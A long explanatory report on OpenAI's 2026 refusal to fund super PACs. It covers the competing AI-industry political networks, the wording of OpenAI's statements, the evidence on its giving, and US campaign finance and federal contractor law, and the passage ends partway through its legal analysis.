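# OpenAI's decision not to fund super PACs

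## The February 2026 memo and the groups it was about

On Thursday 12 February 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, told its employees in a memo that it would not give money to the political groups preparing to spend heavily on that year's US congressional elections. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer and top lobbyist, sent the memo. On the same day Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival and the maker of the chatbot Claude, announced a $20 million gift to one such group.

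According to Gold's CNN article *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, Lehane wrote that OpenAI lets its employees “express their ideological beliefs in terms of who they support”, but that the company itself would not make similar donations any time soon. Lehane told CNN in an interview that OpenAI was not contributing to political action committees or 501(c)(4) nonprofits because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. Lehane also said that AI policy should stand above party politics, and that OpenAI supported a national framework for AI and had already endorsed state and federal bills that year.

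By then OpenAI was trying to influence the campaign in other ways. Earlier in the year, Lehane had published a list of policy proposals for candidates of both parties, including free access to basic AI tools and age verification for children. Semafor called the list unusually detailed for an AI company.

Anthropic, which was founded with a focus on AI safety, took the opposite course and gave $20 million to Public First Action, a new group that favours stricter AI rules. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) argued that time to get AI policy right was running out and that “vast resources” had gone to organisations opposed to safeguards, with little organised effort on the other side.

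The “vast resources” were most likely those of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favours lighter regulation. Its donors included OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and several of OpenAI's biggest investors. Lehane acknowledged these donations in the memo. That evening, Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) described OpenAI as a “top political spender” and Leading the Future as backed by OpenAI. People following the news that Thursday could therefore have read both that OpenAI gave nothing to super PACs and that it backed the richest one in the field. Whether both descriptions can be right depends on whether donations by a company's executives count as the company's own.

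### Five kinds of political group

News reports that week were imprecise about where Anthropic's money was going. CNN and Semafor called the recipient a super PAC, and Bloomberg Government ran the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic had named a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which is neither a super PAC nor a candidate. The rules on who may give, how much, and whether the public finds out differ among the three.

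A **political action committee**, or PAC, is a registered committee that raises and spends money to influence elections. If two hundred dentists pool $50 each to support congressional candidates who share their views on insurance law, they have formed something like a PAC.

A **super PAC** may take unlimited sums from companies and people, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its election spending with them. It mostly buys advertising. Wieder, in *'I got crushed'*, quotes a typical line from an AI-funded advertisement for an Oregon congresswoman: “Standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs”. A viewer could not tell from it that the sponsors care about AI.

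An **employee-funded PAC** carries a company's name but runs on voluntary, capped donations from its staff, and it may give limited sums to candidates. The Federal Election Commission, which oversees money in federal elections, calls this a "separate segregated fund" in *Political Action Committees (PACs)*. If managers at a parcel company each give $20 a month and the fund sends a cheque to a senator's campaign, the money comes from the managers, but the senator will probably associate it with the company.

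A **501(c)(4) nonprofit** is a social-welfare organisation, named after a section of the US tax code. One example from the IRS, the US tax agency, is a group that promotes the legal rights of all the tenants in a community. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as politics is not its primary activity. Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More* explains that critics speak of “dark money” because these groups generally don't have to name their donors publicly.

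A **ballot measure committee** campaigns for or against a proposal that voters decide directly, rather than a candidate. In *What is a California Ballot Measure Committee?* (2020), California's regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission, gives the example of a group of residents who raise $2,000 for newspaper advertisements urging their neighbours to vote yes on a city smoking ban.

### State laws or one federal law

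The super PACs' spending stems from a dispute over who should write the rules for AI. Congress has passed no general AI law, and several states have passed their own. California and New York require transparency and reporting from AI developers, and Illinois also requires outside audits, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. Much of the industry objects that this could lead to fifty different sets of rules. It wants preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter.

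A first attempt to stop states from regulating AI failed in 2025. The House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed the ban after members of both parties opposed it. OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the idea (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*).

President Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he argued that a patchwork of state regimes makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. He also objected to a Colorado law against “algorithmic discrimination”, saying it might force AI models to produce false results.

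The order repeals no state law. It puts pressure on the states in several ways:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of “onerous” state laws. States on that list can lose part of their federal broadband money.
- Two of the president's advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws. The draft had to leave alone state laws on child safety, on most matters of data centre infrastructure and on the state's own purchase and use of AI.

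Only Congress can pass such a bill, so the elections of 3 November 2026, which filled every House seat and about a third of the Senate, were unusually important to AI companies. The winners would decide whether state laws survived and what, if anything, replaced them.

Both camps say they want a federal framework. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reported that Public First Action's first advertisement, launched on the day of Anthropic's gift, supported a Republican senator's bill to write the president's call for a national framework into law. The camps disagree about how strong the framework should be. Trump's order calls for a “minimally burdensome” national standard, while Anthropic opposes preemption unless Congress first enacts stronger safeguards.

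OpenAI favoured a ten-year ban on state AI rules in 2025, but its position shifted in 2026. By July, with federal legislation stuck, Lehane was pursuing what he called “reverse federalism”, in which OpenAI lobbies state by state for laws that add up to a national policy. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised continued support for state legislation until Congress acts.

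Each side accuses the other of self-interest. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of “regulatory capture”, meaning that it was frightening the public to get rules that would suit its business. Anthropic replies that its proposals would increase scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. This partly addresses the worry about small start-ups. It does less to address the worry about competitors abroad, since Anthropic also wants export controls on AI chips, which would hold back Chinese developers.

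### The two networks

Leading the Future, the first of the groups, was launched by its backers in August 2025 with $100 million. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) lists Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity as backers. The network supports candidates of either party who are friendly to the AI industry and opposes those it sees as holding the industry back. It works in both state and federal politics. Josh Vlasto, a Democratic strategist, and Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, run it.

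The central super PAC has two sister committees. According to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, Think Big spends in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. The split presumably helps in primaries, where voters may distrust advertising that seems to come from the other party. The super PACs also have an attached 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Build American AI, which campaigns on the issue of AI.

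The model for this is Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Fairshake also supported friendly candidates in both parties, and it spent heavily against a few prominent critics. It spent $10 million opposing Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic. The two networks also share people. Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors, Vlasto is its spokesman, and Lehane helped launch it. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center argues that AI donors in general, including Anthropic, are copying the crypto industry's approach. The Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, regards the donors as one industry buying influence, although they see themselves as supporting two opposed causes.

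Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First Action in 2025 to counter Leading the Future. In a launch press release quoted in danieleth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, Stewart called for “meaningful oversight of the most powerful technology ever created”. The group wants AI companies to disclose more about how they manage risks, and it supports chip export controls and targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. To decide which candidates to support, it sends them a questionnaire on topics including child protection, AI's effect on jobs, and the balance between state and federal power.

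Leading the Future is centred on a super PAC and also has a nonprofit, while Public First Action is a nonprofit that funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First for both. Super PACs must name their donors, but when the donor is a 501(c)(4) like Public First Action, the filing lists the nonprofit and the people who fund it can stay hidden. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises Public First Action for this lack of transparency. Anthropic's gift is public because the company chose to announce it.

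The arrangement also explains why Lehane mentioned nonprofits. If the refusal had covered only super PACs, OpenAI could still have made the same kind of gift that Anthropic had just made.

### Timeline, August 2025 to November 2026

- **25 August 2025.** Leading the Future launches.
- **25 November 2025.** Defending Our Values, the Republican arm of the Public First network, registers as a super PAC, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks the technology industry's political money.
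- **11 December 2025.** President Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws.
- **12 February 2026.** Anthropic announces its $20 million gift to Public First Action. Lehane tells OpenAI's staff that the company will not make similar donations.
- **19 February 2026.** The two networks meet in one race. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reports $450,000 in support of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI regulation bill, after Leading the Future's side had spent $1.1 million against him.
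- **May 2026.** OpenAI employees press Lehane at a tense meeting to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future, as an employee told Transformer for *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.
- **1 June 2026.** The company publishes a statement on political giving, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026).
- **June 2026.** Bores loses the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, as Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) notes.
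- **21 July 2026.** Anthropic (2026) announces a second $20 million for Public First Action.
- **1 October 2026.** Brockman has told staff that he has no plans for a second $25 million gift to Leading the Future, reports Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. A day later Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, describes internal messages about the dispute.
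- **2 November 2026.** The press reports on another Lehane memo, which deals with AI in the 2028 election and which readers should not confuse with February's. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, covers it.
- **3 November 2026.** Americans vote in the congressional elections.

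## What OpenAI promised and what it left open

OpenAI has not published Lehane's February memo, and the full text does not seem to have leaked. The public knows it through CNN, which quoted one phrase about employees expressing their beliefs and paraphrased the rest. The line that OpenAI would not make similar donations “anytime soon” is CNN's wording. CNN also paraphrased the list of groups OpenAI was avoiding, which came from an interview with Lehane rather than from the memo.

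Little of Lehane's own wording is available, so a one-word difference between two copies of the CNN story is interesting. In the copy on the website of KION, a Californian television station, Gold writes that OpenAI “is not contributing” to such groups. In the copy that Egypt Independent ran, the wording is “is not yet contributing.” The first version only describes a practice, but the added “yet” suggests that OpenAI could see itself contributing later.

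It is unclear which wording came first. The “not yet” copy is longer and includes more from Lehane, such as his acknowledgement of the Brockmans' and investors' donations, so it may be an update CNN made after hearing more from OpenAI. It could equally be an earlier draft that an editor trimmed. The order matters little, because both copies contain “anytime soon”, which leaves OpenAI the option of funding super PACs later.

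### The June statement

On 1 June 2026, after employees had pressed for an answer about Leading the Future, OpenAI issued a statement of its position. It contrasted itself with technology companies that start employee-funded PACs or pay into existing PACs. It wrote that it had no employee-funded PAC and had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. It added, “If our approach changes in the future we will be transparent about it.”

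The two positions overlap less than they seem to at first.

| | February memo and interview | June statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The company. Employees may support whom they like. | The company. Employees may donate to campaigns and political groups, and advise them. |
| What is covered | PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits | Super PACs, an employee-funded PAC, candidates and campaigns |
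| Past or future | Current practice, and an intention for the near future | What OpenAI has and hasn't done so far |
| How long | Not “anytime soon” | No period given |
| Reason | OpenAI wants control of its political spending | None given for not donating |

Lehane mentioned nonprofits in February, but the June statement doesn't. The omission may be innocent, since OpenAI was answering questions about a super PAC and whoever drafted the statement may have had only super PACs in mind. Still, it was an odd omission for a company trying to clear up confusion about its political money, because Anthropic's gift had gone to a 501(c)(4) and Leading the Future has one attached.

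“Campaigns” is also unclear. If it means only the campaigns of people running for office, it adds little to “candidates”. If it includes campaigns for ballot measures, the sentence is hard to reconcile with the ballot measure committee that OpenAI paid for in California. The narrower reading is more natural, since the phrase is “political candidates or campaigns”, but a reader who didn't know about the California committee could easily think OpenAI had spent nothing on any election or ballot measure.

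OpenAI wrote of Leading the Future (LTF) that it “does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations”. The statement is in the present tense, so it covers June 2026 but not the previous year. Transformer reported that Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, was among those who advised that year on setting up the network, including its nonprofit, Build American AI. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Transformer that he “was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up last year” but had no current involvement. OpenAI's statement and Transformer's report may both be true, but someone who read only the statement wouldn't learn that Lehane had helped at the start.

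In the same statement, OpenAI asked political groups in the AI debate to set out their policy positions plainly, to tell people truthfully whose interests they speak for, and to avoid astroturfing, or passing off a paid campaign as a grassroots movement. Days later, according to Transformer, Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. OpenAI had publicly condemned a tactic that the vendor was using. This supports the claim that OpenAI and Leading the Future were not coordinating, although it can't show who was paying whom.

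OpenAI ended by saying that it supports regulation, testing and strong safety standards, and that it would keep making the case “directly, transparently, and in our own name”. This is the closest either text comes to a commitment about how OpenAI will conduct its politics. If OpenAI later paid an outside group to argue on its behalf, people could fairly cite this line against the company. But the line doesn't rule out donations, because a company can argue in its own name and also fund a super PAC.

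### A record, a policy and a promise

A company that has never given to a super PAC can start at any time without contradicting anything it has said. A policy against giving goes further, but the company's managers can drop it when it stops suiting them. A promise not to give is stronger than a policy or a record of not giving, because other people may rely on it and have grounds for complaint if the company gives anyway.

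The June statement describes what OpenAI has done so far, while Lehane's remarks in February amount to a loose policy. OpenAI has not promised in either text to stay out of super PACs, though in June it promised to be open if it changed course. Some hypothetical cases show how much OpenAI could still do without breaking that promise.

Suppose OpenAI pays $5 million in dues to a trade association of software companies, and the association passes $2 million to a super PAC. OpenAI could still truthfully write that it had made no donations to super PACs. Lehane's list from February wouldn't clearly cover the payment, since trade associations usually fall under a different section of the tax code, 501(c)(6). But the reason he gave would still apply, because OpenAI would have given up control of the money.

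In its account of an interview with Lehane, WIRED reported that OpenAI had repeatedly told its employees that it does not "directly" fund any super PACs, according to the newsletter Obsolete, which quotes the passage. Obsolete encourages readers to be suspicious of the word "directly", which would allow for funding through an intermediary. But the word is a reporter's paraphrase, like CNN's "yet", and OpenAI's own sentence in June doesn't contain it. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, though its statements don't rule it out.

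Suppose OpenAI had given $10 million to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit in April 2026. The gift would have gone against what Lehane told CNN two months earlier, but every sentence about donations in the June statement would still have been accurate. The public might never have heard of the gift.

The promise of openness would also matter most for gifts to nonprofits, because people may depend on the donor to tell them about those gifts. A gift to a super PAC would appear in federal filings anyway. OpenAI's phrase “our approach” is broad enough to include nonprofits, and a fair reader would probably assume that it does, but OpenAI did not say so explicitly, though it easily could have.

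Finally, suppose OpenAI gives $50 million to a super PAC in the spring of 2028 and announces it the same morning. Whether or not the law permitted the gift, it would not break any promise OpenAI has made. After two years, "anytime soon" would no longer apply, and the June statement contains no commitment. Critics could still rightly call the gift a reversal.

### Has OpenAI given?

There is good evidence that OpenAI has not funded super PACs. Many journalists and campaigners have looked for its money in 2026, and no report has turned up a filing that names the company. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) examined federal filings for the first quarter, when Leading the Future raised $25 million, all from venture capital. The largest gifts that Transformer lists came from individuals: $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman, and $25 million each from Marc Andreessen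 and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz.

A complaint about the network's reporting doesn't change this. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes the Center's accusation, filed with the Federal Election Commission on 5 May, that Think Big and American Mission, the network's two party-specific super PACs, hid their spending behind shell companies. If so, the public can't properly see where the money went, but the Center did not accuse the super PACs of concealing who had donated it.

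Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Transformer that neither the group nor any affiliated super PAC or 501(c)(4) “has ever received funding from OpenAI”. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it. These denials partly fill the gap that the June statement left, but they cover only Leading the Future and its affiliates, not other nonprofits.

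One piece of contrary evidence is a text message that Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, sent to Transformer on 3 May. It said that four separate entities funded his project and that “OpenAI is just one of them”. When Transformer later asked who did what, Leamer replied that “the corporate funders all have a say” but dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto, who run Leading the Future. He also wrote that Leading the Future funds his group.

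Leamer was in a position to know, so his messages deserve some weight. The most likely explanation is that he was using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. Brockman's $25 million went to Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI, so someone inside the operation might think of part of the budget as OpenAI's. But "corporate funders" is a strange way to describe Brockman and his wife. The flat denials from two organisations probably count for more than a text message, because both would suffer badly if a document proved them wrong. Outsiders can't settle the matter without a public list of Build American AI's donors.

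The other apparent contradiction comes from a September report by Campaign Legal Center, which lists OpenAI and Anthropic, along with Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz, among those who had “collectively given over $180 million” to industry super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms. Taken literally, this means that OpenAI gave money. But the sentence has no footnote and gives only a combined total, so readers can't tell how much OpenAI supposedly gave, when, or to whom.

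In May, the Center had described the money behind Leading the Future more precisely, as coming from investors in AI “including the leaders of OpenAI and Palantir”, which refers to people rather than companies. The September sentence is most likely a less precise account of the same facts. A donation from OpenAI itself would have been significant news, and the Center would hardly have reported it in passing in an introduction.

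Other critics use the same shorthand. In May, the Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, referred to an “OpenAI, Palantir, and Andreessen Horowitz-funded” network. Palantir was presumably included because one of its co-founders, Joe Lonsdale, backed Leading the Future from the start. After the June statement, the Tech Oversight Project accused OpenAI of “outright lies” about its part in creating the super PAC, but the sum it cited was the Brockmans' $25 million, which suggests it didn't know of any contribution from the company itself.

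OpenAI's claim about super PACs is very probably true, and its critics' stronger statements depend on treating Brockman's money as the company's. The case for its claim about nonprofits is weaker, because it relies on the organisations' own statements.

### Altman's remarks, and the weeks after the election

Two days after the June statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed political donations just after meeting Senator Bernie Sanders at the Capitol. According to the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇's *OpenAI CEO奥特曼：不打算为2026年美国中期选举捐款* (2026), Altman said that he did not plan to donate to that year's midterms himself and would like to see money leave politics, but that he sympathized with people in the industry who were giving. He argued that nobody should hold OpenAI to a different standard from its competitors, and that if they joined forces to beat it down with money,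 it had to be able to fight back.

Altman was presumably thinking of Anthropic, among others. His remark suggests that OpenAI would prefer that everyone stop donating but may not hold back forever if its rivals continue, which is hard to reconcile with a firm principle against corporate donations. The remark isn't a plan to donate, though, and he may have been defending Brockman's gift more than reserving the company's right to make one. Anthropic gave its second $20 million in July, and no gift from OpenAI followed.

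By October Altman had told Politico, in an interview that appeared in Russian as ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), that AI companies' spending on midterm campaigns was plainly not working and that he didn't expect political money to make people like the technology more. He also tried to put some distance between OpenAI and the investors behind Leading the Future. Unlike Lehane's worry about control, Altman's objection would no longer apply if super PACs began to win over voters.

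OpenAI had announced no change of policy by early December 2026. Two days before the election, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, described what the company planned to do after it, starting with the session of the outgoing Congress that opened on 9 November. Lehane's team had been collecting proposals since August, including mandatory “speed limits” for the most powerful AI systems, state bills to give communities a say over data centres, help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and a push for international standards. Lehane was also looking ahead to the 2028 presidential candidates, who he thought would have to offer voters more than “AI bad”. The plans involved harder lobbying of Congress and a good deal of publicity, but no donations.

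## What the law lets a company like OpenAI give

Most American companies may give super PACs as much money as they like. OpenAI's position is less clear, because one of its subsidiaries works for the Pentagon and federal law bars government contractors from making such contributions. OpenAI's parent company could probably have given lawfully in 2026, but several legal points are debatable.

### The routes for company money

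| Route | Who may pay | Limit | What becomes public | Who directs the spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to a federal candidate | People and PACs, but not companies | Zero for a company | Larger donors, in the campaign's federal filings | The candidate |
| Super PAC | People and companies, but not federal contractors | None | Larger donors and spending, in regular federal filings | The super PAC, which may listen to donors but may not coordinate with candidates or parties |
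| A company's own election advertising | Companies, but not federal contractors | None | The spending, in federal filings, and the sponsor's name on the advertisement | The company, without involving candidates or parties |
| Employee-funded PAC | Staff and shareholders, voluntarily. The company may pay the running costs. | $5,000 a year from each person, and usually $5,000 per election to each candidate | Larger donors and all gifts to candidates, in regular federal filings | Managers whom the company chooses |
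| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | People and companies, but federal contractors may not give for political purposes | None | Usually nothing about the donors | The nonprofit, within any conditions the donor sets |
| State ballot measure committee, in California | People and companies, including federal contractors | None | Larger donors and spending, in state filings | The committee, which a company may set up itself |
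| Lobbying | The company | None | Total spending and topics, in quarterly reports to Congress | The company |

The strictest rule concerns candidates. The U.S. Code's *Contributions or expenditures by national banks, corporations, or labor organizations* forbids "any corporation whatever" to contribute in a federal election and forbids the company's officers to consent to such a payment. If OpenAI sent $100 to a senator's campaign, both the company and the executive who approved it would be breaking the law.

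The same statute lets a company set up an employee-funded PAC but strictly limits how it asks for money. The company may freely ask its shareholders and its salaried managers and professionals. It may ask the rest of its staff only twice a year, in letters sent to their homes, and must arrange the appeal so that it can't tell who gave $50 or less. It must also tell people that they may refuse, and it may not punish them for refusing.

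Super PACs name their donors, but sometimes months after the gift. When a construction company gave $100,000 to a Democratic super PAC in July 2015, the super PAC disclosed the donation in a report dated 31 January 2016. Super PACs report more often in an election year. The oil company Chevron gave $2.5 million to a Republican super PAC on 7 October 2012, and the super PAC disclosed the gift in a filing before that November's election.

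### Why companies may fund super PACs

Until 2010, federal law also stopped companies from paying for advertisements that urged people to vote for or against a federal candidate. Two court decisions changed this within about two months.

In the first case, a nonprofit corporation called Citizens United had made a hostile documentary about Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it free through cable television shortly before the 2008 presidential primaries. It feared this would count as illegal corporate spending on an election, so it sued. According to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the Supreme Court ruled on 21 January 2010 that the government could not ban independent election spending by corporations.

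Earlier decisions had let Congress limit gifts to candidates because a donor might give money in exchange for favours. The Court saw less danger of such a bargain when someone buys an advertisement without involving the candidate. It concluded that independent spending, including by companies, does not "give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption". It kept the ban on company gifts to candidates and the rules that make advertisers identify themselves.

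*SpeechNow.org v. FEC* extended this argument from advertisers to the people who fund them. SpeechNow was a group of individuals who wanted to pool their money for independent advertising, but the law capped each person's gift to such a group at $5,000 a year. On 26 March 2010 a federal appeals court struck down the cap. According to the FEC's summary, the court reasoned that if independent advertising cannot corrupt a candidate, neither can a gift to a group that only does such advertising. The court kept the requirement that such groups register and disclose their donors.

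SpeechNow planned to take money only from individuals, so its case didn't directly concern companies. But the two decisions together left little reason to treat companies differently from individuals. A company could already spend $10 million on its own independent advertisements, so it would be odd to forbid it from giving the same sum to a group that buys such advertisements. Brown (2022), in *FEC Enforcement Trends*, a review by the law firm Holland & Knight, says the decisions opened super PACs to company money.

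The FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)* defines independent spending narrowly, without reference to donors, as spending that expressly supports or opposes a candidate and is not arranged with the candidate, the candidate's campaign or a political party.

Suppose a toy manufacturer gives $3 million to a super PAC and asks it to spend the money on advertisements praising an Ohio senator. The advertisements are still independent as long as the senator's campaign isn't involved. If the senator's campaign manager asks for them instead, they are not independent, even if the manufacturer had no say in them. In the SpeechNow case, a lower court described the group as speaking as its donors' "proxy".

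Critics dispute the claim that independent spending can't corrupt. Campaign Legal Center argues that a super PAC's money can decide who wins a close race and how the winner later votes, and it wants to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited spending. A senator can know who paid for a $10 million campaign without having spoken to the donor. This is a good reason to doubt the courts' reasoning, but it is still the law.

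### The federal contractor ban

Companies that work for the federal government face an older ban on contributing to federal elections. Brown traces it to 1940, when Congress wanted to stop party bosses from pressuring government contractors for money. For decades the ban hardly mattered to corporations, because other laws already kept them from contributing. After the 2010 decisions, many executives began giving to super PACs without noticing that the contractor ban still applied.

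*Contributions by Government contractors*, section 30119 of title 52 of the U.S. Code, applies to anyone who contracts with the federal government to provide personal services, goods, land or buildings, if Congress supplies any of the money. A contractor may not contribute, or promise to contribute, "directly or indirectly", to a party, a political committee or a candidate, or "to any person for any political purpose or use". Nobody may knowingly ask a contractor for a contribution, so a super PAC that asks a company it knows to be a contractor for one also breaks the law.

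The ban starts when the government asks for proposals or begins negotiations, whichever happens first. It lasts until the contractor finishes the work or the negotiations end, whichever happens later. A company that bids for a Navy contract and loses is therefore covered by the ban until the negotiations end.

There are several exceptions:

- Officers, employees and shareholders of a contractor may give their own money. This covers Greg Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future, if the money was really his. Llewelyn Engel, a lawyer writing in Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* (2026), warns that the exception can fail if the company reimburses the donor or lends its resources.
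- A contractor may set up an employee-funded PAC and pay its running costs.
- A contractor may spend money on state and local elections. The statute mentions any "candidate for public office", which could include a governor or a mayor, but the FEC's regulation, which appears in eCFR's *Federal Contractors*, limits the ban to federal elections.

Three individual contractors challenged the law in *Wagner v. FEC*, arguing that it violated their freedom of speech. A federal appeals court unanimously upheld it on 7 July 2015. According to the FEC (2015), the court found that the ban protects the public from the sale of contracts for donations and helps officials award contracts on merit. The court relied on a long record of contractors and politicians trying to make such deals. It also noted that the ban ends with the contract and leaves contractors free to take part in politics in other ways.

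The court's ruling was narrow. Two of the three contractors had finished their federal work by then, so the court considered only the third, who wanted to give to candidates and parties. Pillsbury's *DC Circuit Upholds 44-Year-Old Ban*, a law firm's note on the case, points out that the judges did not rule on corporate contractors or on gifts to super PACs.

The two appeals court decisions are in tension. SpeechNow treats gifts to super PACs as incapable of corrupting anyone, while Wagner treats gifts from contractors as a serious risk. A contractor's gift to a super PAC falls into both categories. The FEC says the ban applies, and Brown finds its commissioners unwilling to consider free-speech arguments against the ban.

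### What happens to companies that break the ban

The FEC appears to have first fined a contractor for a super PAC gift in 2017, according to Campaign Legal Center's *FEC Fines Government Contractor that Gave Hillary Clinton Super PAC $200,000*. The Center had helped bring the complaint. The contractor, a Massachusetts builder called Suffolk Construction, had given Priorities USA Action $100,000 in July 2015 and another $100,000 that December. At the time, it was working for the Army Corps of Engineers on a vehicle depot at West Point.

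Suffolk argued that federal contracts made up only a "small fraction" of its business. The FEC (2017) replied that Suffolk was still a contractor and that $200,000 was not a trivial gift. Suffolk had received a modification to an older contract thirteen days before its first donation, and the FEC inferred that this was enough to trigger the ban.

The super PAC returned the money on 30 June 2016, the day after a newspaper reported on the donations. Under the FEC's *Conciliation Agreement* (2017), Suffolk paid a $34,000 penalty, or 17 per cent of its donations. The agreement contains no finding that Suffolk knowingly broke the law.

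Brown's review of 17 later cases shows that this penalty was typical. The FEC fined nine of the companies between 9 and 24 per cent of their gifts. All nine got at least some of their money back, so their main costs were the fine and legal fees. Of the eight companies that were not fined, seven had given less than $25,000. The other had given more, but its federal work was three small sales of tyres and repairs. Brown adds that some commissioners seemed uneasy about the refunds and might start making companies surrender illegal gifts to the Treasury.

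The ban deters companies less when the FEC can't act. The Commission needs four members to make decisions, and it had fewer in late 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year* (2025). The newspaper found that several companies, including Google, General Motors and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, had given to national political committees that year while they, or another part of the same business, held federal contracts. Some of these gifts may have been lawful, because the FEC often treats a parent company and its subsidiaries as different donors.

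### Parent companies and subsidiaries

The leading case on this concerns the $2.5 million that Chevron Corporation gave to the Congressional Leadership Fund in October 2012. Its subsidiary Chevron U.S.A. held federal contracts, but Chevron Corporation said that it held none itself.

The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2014) applies a test with two conditions. The subsidiary must be a "separate and distinct legal entity", and the parent must have enough revenue from other sources to cover the gift.

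Chevron met both conditions. The parent and the subsidiary had incorporated in different states, had separate managements and shared few directors and officers. They had the same address and possibly the same chief executive, but that didn't change the result. The parent also received far more than $2.5 million in dividends from subsidiaries that had no federal contracts. A government database listed "Chevron Corporation" as a contractor, but some of the entries belonged to a company that made chevron-shaped badges, and Chevron said the listings were wrong or out of date.

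Inside Political Law's *In Chevron Case, FEC Brings Clarity to the Federal Contractor Ban* (2014) reports that the commissioners voted five to one to dismiss the complaint, in line with the agency's long-standing practice. The vote crossed party lines, so other companies can rely on the decision with some confidence.

The League of Women Voters objected that a contractor could escape the ban by creating a separate company on paper. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, the campaign group that brought the complaint, told the Washington Examiner that the distinction “essentially guts the law”, since officials who award contracts will know which company is behind the gift. His point is hard to answer if the purpose of the ban is to stop companies from buying contracts. Some state and local authorities have rejected Chevron's reasoning under their own laws, but federal donors only have to satisfy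 the FEC and the federal courts.

### Could OpenAI have given?

OpenAI had at least two open agreements with the federal government when Lehane sent his memo on 12 February 2026, and it announced a third later that month.

- In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded an agreement worth up to $200 million for prototype AI tools. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) names the recipient as OpenAI Public Sector LLC. The department committed only $1,999,998 at the start. By March 2026 that had barely changed, but the end date had moved to June 2027, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a record from a company that collects government contract data.
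- In October 2025 U.S. Cyber Command awarded OpenAI Public Sector an agreement worth up to $3.5 million for training on an AI platform. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* gives its term as one year.
- On 28 February 2026 OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026) reported that the two sides were not thought to have signed a formal contract yet. It is unclear which OpenAI entity was the party to the deal.

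The law is settled on three points: none of these entities could give to a federal candidate, the small size of the federal work would be no defence, and the ban would not stop OpenAI from spending on a California ballot measure. A lawyer would dispute several other points.

One question is whether OpenAI Public Sector is a contractor at all. Its two earlier awards are "other transaction agreements", which the Pentagon uses to buy prototypes outside the ordinary procurement rules. OpenAI could argue that such an agreement isn't a "contract" under the ban, but it would probably lose. Although the FEC doesn't seem to have ruled on this, under its regulation a contract "includes" negotiated procurements and written contracts for property or personal services, which suggests that the list is not complete. The government also pays the company public money for its work under these agreements, which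 is the relationship Congress was worried about.

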